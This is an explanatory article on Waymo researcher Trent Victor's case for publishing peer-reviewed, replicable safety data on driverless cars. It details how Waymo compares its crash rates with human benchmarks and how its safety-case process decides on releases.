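# Trent Victor's case for peer-reviewed safety evidence on driverless cars

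## What Trent Victor argues about proving driverless cars safe

Trent Victor is director of safety research and best practices at Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. His job covers Waymo's safety publications and its work with outside groups that write industry standards. In interviews, talks and co-signed papers since 2020, Victor has argued that a company should prove its driverless cars safe roughly as researchers support any empirical claim, by publishing its data and methods, submitting them to peer review, and letting others repeat the analysis.

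Victor came to driverless-car safety from research on why people crash. ITU's *Trent Victor*, a speaker biography from the UN's telecoms agency, lists earlier posts as senior technical leader at the Volvo Cars Safety Centre and adjunct professor of driver behaviour at Chalmers, a Swedish technical university. Swiss Re's *Trent Victor*, a profile from the reinsurance company, gives his specialities as collision causation, injury severity and naturalistic driving (the study of ordinary drivers through recordings of everyday trips), and lists more than 100 papers and 36 patents. This background is relevant because judging whether a machine drives more safely than people requires knowing how often and how badly people crash, which is harder to measure than the machine's record.

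### Some terms, and the federal reporting order

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, without a human driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), distinguishes it from driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but, NHTSA says, requires the human to "remain fully engaged in the driving task at all times". Waymo measures how much its driverless fleet drives in rider-only miles, its term for miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Despite the name, these include miles with no passenger aboard.

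A human benchmark is the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in comparable places. In peer review, a journal asks independent experts to examine a paper before accepting it. Reviewers mostly judge the method and reasoning as written and seldom redo the analysis, so replication is a separate demand.

Much of the public crash record comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the current rules, described in a NHTSA notice of May 2026, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly, with a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes involving automated driving systems. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* noted in October 2025 that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that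 the agency planned a rule to make it permanent. Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reports essential to the agency's oversight in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, its response to NHTSA's request to extend and modify the reporting.

### The publishing record before 2024

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) was Waymo's first large release of safety data, and Victor was the third of its five authors. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, plus 65,000 miles with nobody in that seat. It includes every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Of the 47 events, 18 happened and 29 were simulated.

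The count includes simulated events because an operator who takes over may prevent a crash, so counting only real crashes would make the software look safer than it is. For each takeover, the team reran the software from the moment before the operator stepped in and computed where the car would have gone. If that path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model simulated how the other person would have reacted. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian when the operator judged it unnecessary and kept up speed. A car following behind had no reason to brake in reality, so replaying its recorded path would show it hitting the Waymo. The second model gives the following driver a plausible reaction time and a chance to brake or swerve. The team counted the event only if the vehicles still touched, and in more than 99.9% of takeovers they did not.

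Schwall and colleagues called such simulations informative but not definitive. To their credit, they ran the 2019 software version, because they thought a newer one, having already learned from those same takeovers, would give misleading results. But the models of human reactions were proprietary, so an outsider could read how Waymo arrived at the 29 simulated contacts but couldn't rerun the calculation. Of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, three were real and five were simulated. Schwall and colleagues presented "the example set by publicly sharing this type of safety information" as one of the paper's long-term contributions, an early form of the argument Victor later made in interviews.

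By January 2023 Waymo had driven a million rider-only miles, and simulated takeovers were no longer needed. In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Waymo's accompanying post, *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), also listed 18 minor contacts, including one in which the wind blew a plastic sign into a car.

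Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If crashes occur independently, two in a million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in four million miles to seven in one million. Waymo's post nevertheless presented the results as further evidence that the system was already "reducing injuries and fatalities on the road". A million miles could not support the claim about fatalities, which are so rare among human drivers that having none over that distance means little. The post is written in the company's voice and has no byline, so the overstatement is Waymo's and not necessarily Victor's.

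### What Victor has said

Victor's most quoted remarks come from two interviews with The Verge. In March 2023 Waymo published a framework for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its primary authors were Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), and Victor contributed. "What we're doing is trying to show our results and gain trust," Victor told The Verge's transportation editor, Andrew Hawkins, in *Waymo is taking on the task of writing a safety case* (2023). He said the company also wanted to "get everyone moving towards the same direction", meaning regulators and competitors. He warned against regulating too tightly, calling the technology "something that you don't want to put some arcane rules around".

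Victor gave a talk for ITU about a year later. The web address of his slides, *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, suggests 2021, but their contents are later. They cite *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, a December 2023 study by Kusano, Scanlon, Victor and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles, and they give the fleet's total as more than 10 million rider-only miles. Since Waymo had passed 22 million by June 2024, the talk probably dates from the first half of that year. One slide, headed "Valid Comparison", sets Waymo's crash data beside "status quo" crash data and makes the comparison depend on the rule for which crashes to include. Another describes work in more than 20 standards groups or committees.

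Victor made his clearest statement on replication in September 2024, when Waymo opened its Safety Impact Hub, a public web page of crash comparisons, methods and downloadable data. In *Waymo thinks it can overcome robotaxi skepticism with lots of safety data* (2024), he told Hawkins, "This matters a lot to us," and added, "to be trusted." Waymo had by then written dozens of research papers and submitted many to peer-reviewed journals, several of which had accepted them. Victor said he felt "privileged to have the opportunity to publish". He said Waymo was "allowing people to replicate the results" by offering the data for download, and invited them to "see what we did, extend it, look at it through new lenses".

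### The argument as premises and conclusion

Victor has not set the argument out formally in these statements. Put together from them and from the papers, it runs like this:

1. The public has no way to judge a company's bare claim that its cars are safe.
2. Raw crash counts mislead, because driverless fleets and human drivers report crashes differently.
3. Open methods and data let outsiders find errors and improve the analysis.
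4. Shared methods make companies comparable with one another.
5. So companies should publish their data and methods, submit them to peer review and let others replicate the results.

Victor implies that people would not, or should not, simply take a company's word that its cars are safe, since otherwise it would not need to show results to gain their trust. Hawkins went further and wrote that Waymo knows it needs independent groups to verify its data, but that is the reporter's interpretation. Waymo also has a commercial motive, which Schwall and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that its safety goal requires public acceptance as well as good driving. A company that publishes to win trust has a reason to publish results that make it look good. Publishing regularly, whatever the results, is a partial remedy, and so is keeping a public record of changes. Waymo (2025), in its release notes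 for the hub, links to past versions of the data and explains changes in the methods.

The claim about raw counts has the best support, mostly from papers Victor co-wrote. The million-mile data include 20 contact events, only two of which are comparable to the federal sample. Human drivers rarely report nudging a bollard, but a Waymo car records the contact and the company may have to report it. Comparing all 20 events with human police records would make the fleet look far worse than a like-for-like comparison would. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo safety researcher, made a similar point to Hawkins in 2024 about the fleet's federal crash reports, 43% of which involved a change in speed of less than one mile per hour.

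Correcting for this takes judgement, though. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which Victor co-wrote, said that setting a human benchmark "is not a simple matter". Drivers vary widely, databases record severity in different ways, and data on the worst crashes are thin. The paper also rejected comparing an automated system only with people driving at their worst, because by that standard its safety "would not be in question". The choice of which crashes and drivers to include affects the result, and the company making that choice has a stake in it. If raw counts mislead, somebody has to adjust them, and readers' need to see those adjustments is the strongest reason for openness in the whole argument.

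Victor says that outsiders should replicate and extend the work. His 2024 remarks are about adding complexity and advancing the science, so it is an inference that outsiders would catch Waymo's errors. An outsider who downloads Waymo's files and reproduces its percentages has checked the arithmetic and perhaps the choice of benchmark, but checking the inputs is harder. A crash rate is calculated from crashes and miles. The Standing General Order puts the crashes on a federal record, although the companies file the reports themselves. The mileage comes from Waymo, and according to Hawkins, the hub's figures for each city were previously unreported.

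The 2023 publication on the safety case was a framework, and a Waymo spokesperson, Julia Ilina, told Hawkins that actual safety cases usually go to regulators because they often contain "sensitive and business-critical information". Victor's invitation to replicate therefore covers the crash comparisons but not the internal evidence Waymo uses in deciding to deploy.

Of the premises, comparability between companies has the least direct support in Victor's own words. "The same direction" could mean common metrics, or only a common style of argument. Waymo's publicity is a little more specific. *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) expressed the hope that sharing methods would encourage discussion of safety metrics across the industry. The premise also depends on other companies. Hawkins observed that Cruise, Zoox and Motional had their own approaches, which they would probably prefer to Waymo's.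 Open data from one company allows a comparison with human drivers, but not with a rival that publishes nothing.

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana, not Victor, made the sharpest public complaint about such rivals. Asked in October 2025 which companies were making roads safer, she replied, "they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets" (O'Kane, 2025, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*, TechCrunch). Victor's remarks to The Verge don't criticise any competitor by name or attack anyone's marketing claims. Waymo's July 2023 post *The Waymo Driver is already improving road safety* calls transparency about safety performance "important", but the company's chief safety officer wrote it in the first person, so it isn't evidence of Victor's views.

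Waymo has followed the advice on peer review at least in part. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, again including Victor, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study of 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study is retrospective, meaning that it measures safety from crashes after deployment. By the time a journal publishes such a study, a company that updates its software often will be running a newer version than the one studied.

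### "Arcane rules" and the rules now in preparation

Victor's 2023 objection to "arcane rules" matched Waymo's position at the time. Hawkins reported that Waymo had urged NHTSA not to adopt a "prescriptive" approach, and Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) said the company had long advocated regulation built on a detailed safety case. None of this amounts to opposing regulation as such, but it does leave publication voluntary. That is a problem for Victor's argument, because the companies with the worst numbers have the least reason to publish them.

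Federal policy has since moved towards requirements. In July 2026 Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on new safety rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda describes a related NHTSA plan at an earlier stage. The agency would seek public comment on how to assess ADS safety, and expects eventually to identify driving skills that companies must demonstrate in "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Depending on their detail, those tests could become the kind of rule Victor warned about. The plan also calls for metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. If NHTSA applied the same metrics to all companies and published the results, readers could compare the companies' safety, which Waymo cannot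 make possible by publishing alone.

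## How a driverless fleet is compared with human drivers

Any such metric starts from a crash rate, but comparing Waymo's unadjusted rate with the human one would be unfair, mostly to Waymo. As the million-mile data showed, Waymo records trivial contacts that people rarely report, and until June 2025 the Standing General Order required companies to report any property damage. Kusano and colleagues cite NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo's cars also drive in dense cities, where people crash more often per mile than elsewhere.

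A fair comparison also requires measuring human drivers by crashed vehicles per mile, because a company counts its own cars' crashes over its own cars' miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first number makes a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it should.

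### Building the benchmark

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, set out the method behind Waymo's later comparisons. All six authors, including Victor, worked at Waymo. They took human crash counts from police records and human mileage from public road statistics. The main alternative is naturalistic driving data, which capture many minor collisions but too few serious crashes to calculate a rate.

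The human benchmark for minor crashes depends heavily on the data used. For San Francisco crashes with any damage or injury, estimates based on police records ranged from 10.5 to 17.9 crashed vehicles per million miles, depending on the correction for unreported crashes. A study of ride-hail drivers in the same city found a rate of 64.9. Kusano and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which benchmark was appropriate, and urged caution about the property-damage comparison.

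The analysts next match the human driving to Waymo's by including only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, in the counties where Waymo operates. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a later paper by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extended the benchmarks to freeways. To combine cities, the analysts weight each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there. In the 7.1 million-mile study, about three quarters of the miles were in Phoenix, where the human injury rate was 1.88 per million miles, and a quarter were in San Francisco, where it was 5.55. The blended benchmark was 2.78, and San Francisco accounted for about half of it.

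Crash rates also vary within a city, so since October 2024 Waymo has weighted the human crash rates by how much its cars drive in each area. It publishes that mileage by map cell so that others can repeat the adjustment. It can't adjust for time of day because the public statistics give human mileage only as an annual average.

The two sides must also count the same outcome. Police databases leave out parked cars and cars that nothing touched, so Waymo's analysts remove those cases from its federal reports. One of the crashes they removed involved two human-driven cars that collided behind a Waymo car. They then sort the rest by severity:

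- **Police-reported:** Waymo took this comparison off the hub's main display in June 2025, because California's records miss many property-damage crashes. The figures stayed in the downloads.
- **Any reported injury:** someone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car, reportedly suffered at least a minor injury.
- **Airbag deployment:** an airbag went off in any vehicle involved. A separate count covers only the Waymo car's own airbags.
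- **Serious injury or worse:** the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo requests the police report when its federal filing alleges a serious injury or a death, and marks the case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

Researchers then adjust the human injury rate for crashes that never reach police records. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the recorded rate is 68% of the true one, so dividing by 0.68 raises it by nearly half. In the 7.1 million-mile study, this raised the benchmark from 1.91 to about 2.8. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks are not adjusted, which if anything makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

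The 32% figure is a national estimate that combines a phone survey, insurance data and police records. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between places and that a confidence interval for the estimate is hard to compute.

Finally, Waymo's analysts calculate a confidence interval for the crash rate. They treat the number of crashes as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare, independent events. The lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and the upper limit is the rate that would give the same chance of a count as low or lower. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the driverless side. In an example on the hub with 34 Waymo airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval hardly changes once the human mileage exceeds 100 million. But these intervals account only for chance, so they would not reflect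 the error if a wrong underreporting adjustment shifted the whole result.

### The 7.1 million-mile study, before and after review

Kusano and colleagues applied this method to all of Waymo's rider-only driving up to October 2023. The first version of their paper, posted that December, reported three injury crashes, all minor. That was 0.41 per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.78, an 85% reduction. Police-reported crashes were 57% lower, at 2.1 per million miles against 4.85. Waymo (2023) opened its announcement with both percentages. Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* gave a more careful estimate, putting the human injury rate at four to seven times Waymo's, depending on the calculation.

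In the version that *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, the reductions are 80% for injury crashes and 55% for police-reported crashes. Waymo's injury rate rose from 0.41 to 0.6 crashes per million miles, or from three crashes to four over 7.14 million miles, while the human benchmark barely changed. For police-reported crashes, Waymo's rate stayed at 2.1 and the human benchmark fell from 4.85 to 4.68, probably because Scanlon and colleagues had revised their paper. They posted the revision on 24 July 2024, the same day that Kusano and colleagues posted their second version.

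The abstract doesn't explain the fourth injury crash. One possible reason, inferred from the dates, is a change in the counting rule. On 24 October 2024, the day the final manuscript went online, the hub began to include crashes whose written account mentioned an injury of unknown severity. The injury result for Phoenix alone also stopped being statistically significant, which would fit if the extra crash happened there.

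The abstract's wording also became more modest. The first version said Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage or injury was "in general" lower than the human benchmarks. The accepted version reported a significant decrease in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others.

The two versions don't show how much of this was due to the reviewers, since authors also correct their own work. The revisions made the paper more accurate about its weakest comparison, and both headline numbers became less favorable to the company, but the findings weren't overturned. The first version's confidence interval for the injury reduction ran from 51% to 98%, so the revised figure of 80% was well inside it. Adding one crash moved the estimate by five points, so it was less precise than "85%" suggested. Waymo's research page for the study still gives the rate as 0.41, which the peer-reviewed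 version superseded.

### Larger studies and insurance claims

By 56.7 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had been in enough crashes to divide them by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* sorted them into eleven groups already common in human crash research, because a good overall average could hide one kind of crash that the software handles badly. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

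The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Its researchers counted liability claims that an insurer had paid or would probably pay, which is a rough measure of who was responsible. Waymo's crash studies include crashes regardless of fault, and many happened while the Waymo car was properly stopped. The first Swiss Re study, which Victor co-wrote, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims.

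The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results: Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Against drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The comparison with these newer cars, which have better safety features, answers the objection that Waymo only looks good beside old vehicles. The study is still listed on the hub as under peer review.

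The claims results don't depend on police reporting, and they agree in direction with the crash studies. Waymo collaborated on both, so neither is independent of the company.

### The September 2026 figures

The hub's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. All rates below are in crashed vehicles per million miles.

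| Outcome | Underreporting adjustment | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 32% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | None | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag in the Waymo car | None | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | None | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Without the underreporting adjustment, the injury reduction would be about 74%. The airbag results don't need this adjustment. A Waymo car between trips has nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no better. But its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

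The serious-injury figure is the most striking, but it is based on the fewest crashes. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over this distance. Waymo had 55 fewer, which leaves three. If the crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a count of three is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

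San Francisco has a large influence on the overall injury result. Waymo's injury rate is similar in all five metropolitan areas, between 0.52 and 0.86, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected human injury crashes. Without it, the reduction across the other four areas is about 73%. That is still large, but an error in San Francisco's benchmark would noticeably change the overall figure.

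The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. At intersections, the hub shows 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. For front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, it shows 88 against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48%.

The benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 7, or 7.5% of that number, which is a reduction of about 93%. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true average runs from 2.8 crashes, where 7 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 14.4, where 7 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Compared with the predicted 93, those limits give a reduction of between 84% and 97%.

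An earlier 2026 version of the hub, with data to March, had 6 crashes against 81 expected, and the same calculation gives the same range. This calculation treats the 93 expected crashes as exact, but that figure is an estimate. Without the adjustment for underreporting, it would be about 63, and the reduction would be 89%, with a lower limit of about 77%. That would still strongly support the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians.

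Every few months Waymo applies methods from its peer-reviewed papers to new crash data, but these updates are not themselves peer reviewed. Some of the crash classification takes human judgement, such as reading a crash narrative for signs of injury or checking video to see whether an airbag deployed. In January 2025 Waymo disclosed that an earlier data download had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the rates on its web page had been correct. Victor invites people to recalculate those rates from the download, and anyone who had tried could have found the mismatch.

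### The RAVE checklist

The nearest thing to an outside standard for these comparisons is the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing automated and human crash rates. Scanlon, Teoh, Kidd and colleagues published it in *RAVE Checklist* (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The checklist grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, according to *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

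Victor is one of the fifteen authors, along with his Waymo colleagues Scanlon, the lead author, and Kusano. Eric Teoh and David Kidd are from IIHS. The others include researchers from Chalmers, the University of Michigan's transportation institute, an insurer, and two other driverless-vehicle companies, Cruise and Torc Robotics. Waymo employees and outsiders therefore wrote the checklist together, so it isn't an independent check on Waymo. Teoh later led IIHS's own 2026 study of Waymo's crashes.

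The recommendations cover the validity of the comparison, openness about how the researchers made it, and the presentation of results. For validity, the main recommendation is to align the human and automated data as closely as the available records allow, much as described above. For presentation, it is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. In the example given, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes compared with 750,000 for humans, and another goes 500,000 compared with 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

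A reader could apply the same principles to any company's claim. If a firm announced that its cars go twice as far between crashes as human drivers do, the reader would need to know which crashes it counted for each, whether the human miles came from similar streets, and how many crashes the figure is based on. Waymo assessed its own 56.7-million-mile study against the checklist in an online appendix, and says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

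For most companies, though, crash rates can't be calculated, because only a few operators make their mileage available, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. The paper therefore compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that rear-end crashes make up a larger share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes less often.

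## Why Waymo also builds a safety case

A crash rate describes driving that has already happened, so Waymo can't use it to decide whether to release new software or open in a new city. Aurora (2021), a company developing self-driving trucks, argued that driving more test miles first wouldn't solve this. It quoted an estimate by the research institute RAND that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability on injuries and deaths. Aurora added that the company would have to drive those miles again after any change to the software or hardware. Even Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are too few to compare deaths, and many were driven with older software.

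Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that several cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo then filed a recall over closed freeway lanes and said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the problem.

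Five days before the ban, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo listed no collisions in its recall filing for this problem either.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to judge a release before the crash data exist. Other industries made such arguments first, often after a disaster. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which presents the framework Victor contributed to, cites the inquiries into the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Columbia.

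The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, a vehicle safety standard, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

Suppose a fleet halved injuries overall but occasionally hit cyclists in a way that no attentive driver would. People could reasonably disagree about whether the lower total made up for the new danger, and no calculation can settle that disagreement. Different kinds of risk are also hard to add together, because a hacking vulnerability, a stranded car and a slow reaction to a pedestrian have no obvious common unit. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, accept that nobody can yet combine all these risks into one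 figure.

Regulators elsewhere have the same difficulty. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules also define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. But the rules leave it unclear how a company should deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

### The 2023 framework

Favarò and colleagues first divide the top-level goal by the source of potential harm, which they call the layered approach. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Each kind needs its own acceptance criteria, meaning explicit tests of whether the remaining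 risk is low enough.

For driving behaviour, the authors then map what each test covers. They ask how severe the possible harm is, whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake, and whether its systems were working normally. They also distinguish between obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts, and escaping a collision once a conflict has begun. They separate criteria that apply to single events from those that apply only to averages. The map helps the company find gaps. For example, if every test covers conflicts that other drivers start, none checks how often the Waymo car starts one.

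The dynamic approach concerns when Waymo makes the judgement. Engineers try to build safety in during development, the company predicts whether a particular release will be safe enough, and it later checks that prediction against data from the road. Each decision applies only to a stated vehicle, type of operation, driving environment and fleet size. Waymo's 2025 post *Safe to Deploy* says the company repeats the analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles.

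Under the credible approach, Waymo's safety staff assess whether the case should be believed. They work down from the goal, asking whether each criterion is reasonable and whether meeting all of them would show that the goal has been met. They also work up from the evidence to judge how rigorous each test was and whether it covered enough situations. In addition, they check whether employees follow the procedures described.

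Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher, had warned that people writing a safety case tend to collect evidence for a conclusion they already hold. Waymo's template therefore has a column for limitations and another for counterarguments, where the writers must explain why they rejected the alternatives. The lead writers didn't develop the tests, and a separate reviewer looks for bias, but they all work at Waymo.

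### One claim, from goal to evidence

Favarò and colleagues illustrate the structure with collision-avoidance testing. Put in plain words, the argument goes like this:

1. Waymo's driverless ride service poses no unreasonable risk.
2. That requires, among other things, an acceptable risk from the way its cars drive.
3. So when another road user does something surprising, a car in working order must avoid a collision or reduce the harm about as well as people could reasonably expect.
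4. Waymo treats this as satisfied if, across each group of test scenarios, the software does at least as well as a simulated attentive driver.
5. Waymo must then defend two further claims, that this criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it.
6. Each supporting argument links to evidence in Waymo's internal files.

Outsiders can examine in some detail whether the criterion is reasonable. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk or distracted, a standard that no real person meets all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when placed in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. That figure supports using NIEON as a demanding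 benchmark, but it doesn't measure how well Waymo's software performs.

For the second claim, Waymo's engineers take scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, their own road testing and expert knowledge. They stage many of them on a test track, record what the sensors detect, and run new software against those recordings in simulation. They also use simulated sensor data, especially for situations that are hard to stage. NIEON gets the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right without having to choose, so Waymo doesn't require its software to outperform NIEON in every scenario.

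The paper includes results for the San Francisco and Phoenix services, so some of the evidence is public. But the test leaves out sensor failures and conflicts that the Waymo car starts. The engineers don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so nobody can convert a pass into a crash rate. The test also depends on Waymo having thought of the right scenarios.

### Twelve criteria and who applies them

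Collision avoidance is one of twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. Favarò, Victor and their colleagues list them in the 2025 paper. The criteria are grouped below by what they test.

| What is tested | Criteria | What Waymo looks at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Component faults, openings for attackers, unmet engineering requirements |
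| Crashes and injuries | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment | Reactions to others' mistakes, expected crash rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, situations likely to cause grave injury |
| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress; rules of the road | Improper stops, stranded cars, compliance with traffic law |
| Finding and fixing problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | The worst plausible result of each bug, overdue fixes, new dangers found on the road |

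The conduct criteria cover behaviour that crash rates don't measure, such as passing a school bus. Under field safety, Waymo can suspend some or all of its service, and it paused driverless freeway rides in every market after the California ban.

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to loosen them after a bad result. It can approve a release with restrictions, for example by capping the fleet's mileage, excluding driving in dense fog or starting with a few cars in one city.

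The board weighs the twelve results by qualitative judgement, not by a formula. A single failed indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This approach avoids false precision and lets the board act on a serious danger that an average would hide, but two boards with the same reports could reach different decisions. Everyone in the approval chain works for a company that wants to expand, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how close the decisions were.

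### Predicted crashes and simulated drivers

The review compares a new release with human drivers partly by predicting its collision risk. Analysts combine crashes and near-crashes from testing and past service with simulated ones to estimate the release's crash rate at each level of severity. They then compare those rates with a human benchmark adjusted for similar driving conditions. After release, the observed crash rates on the Safety Impact Hub provide a check on the prediction.

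That benchmark reflects ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Collision-avoidance tests compare the car with an attentive driver, but only after someone else has created a conflict. The two comparisons reveal different weaknesses, because a car could beat the average crash rate by rarely making its own mistakes and still react worse than an attentive driver to someone else's.

In June 2026 Waymo announced a more elaborate simulated driver called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly models when a person would react. Waymo (2026) says ReD also models how a careful driver revises beliefs about what others will do, chooses a manoeuvre and avoids getting into danger. It runs without human annotation, which would remove some of the expert judgement NIEON required.

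The research behind ReD comes from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, and has appeared in *Nature Communications*. Victor isn't an author of the preprint. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulate a driver using a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver expects others to follow the rules, so it doesn't brake for every oncoming car. If one crosses into its lane, it drops that assumption, and its current plan starts to look likely to end in a crash. Evidence against that plan builds up, and when it reaches a threshold, the simulated driver compares a limited number of new plans. The model also includes the 0.2 seconds the driver needs to move its foot between the pedals.

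The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human data on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car crossing the line. They then applied it unchanged to a third, in which a car fails to yield at an intersection, and it closely matched what people did in a driving simulator. This match is better evidence for the model than its fit to the first two situations. But all three involve another vehicle, so the study doesn't show how well the model represents a driver's reaction to a pedestrian.

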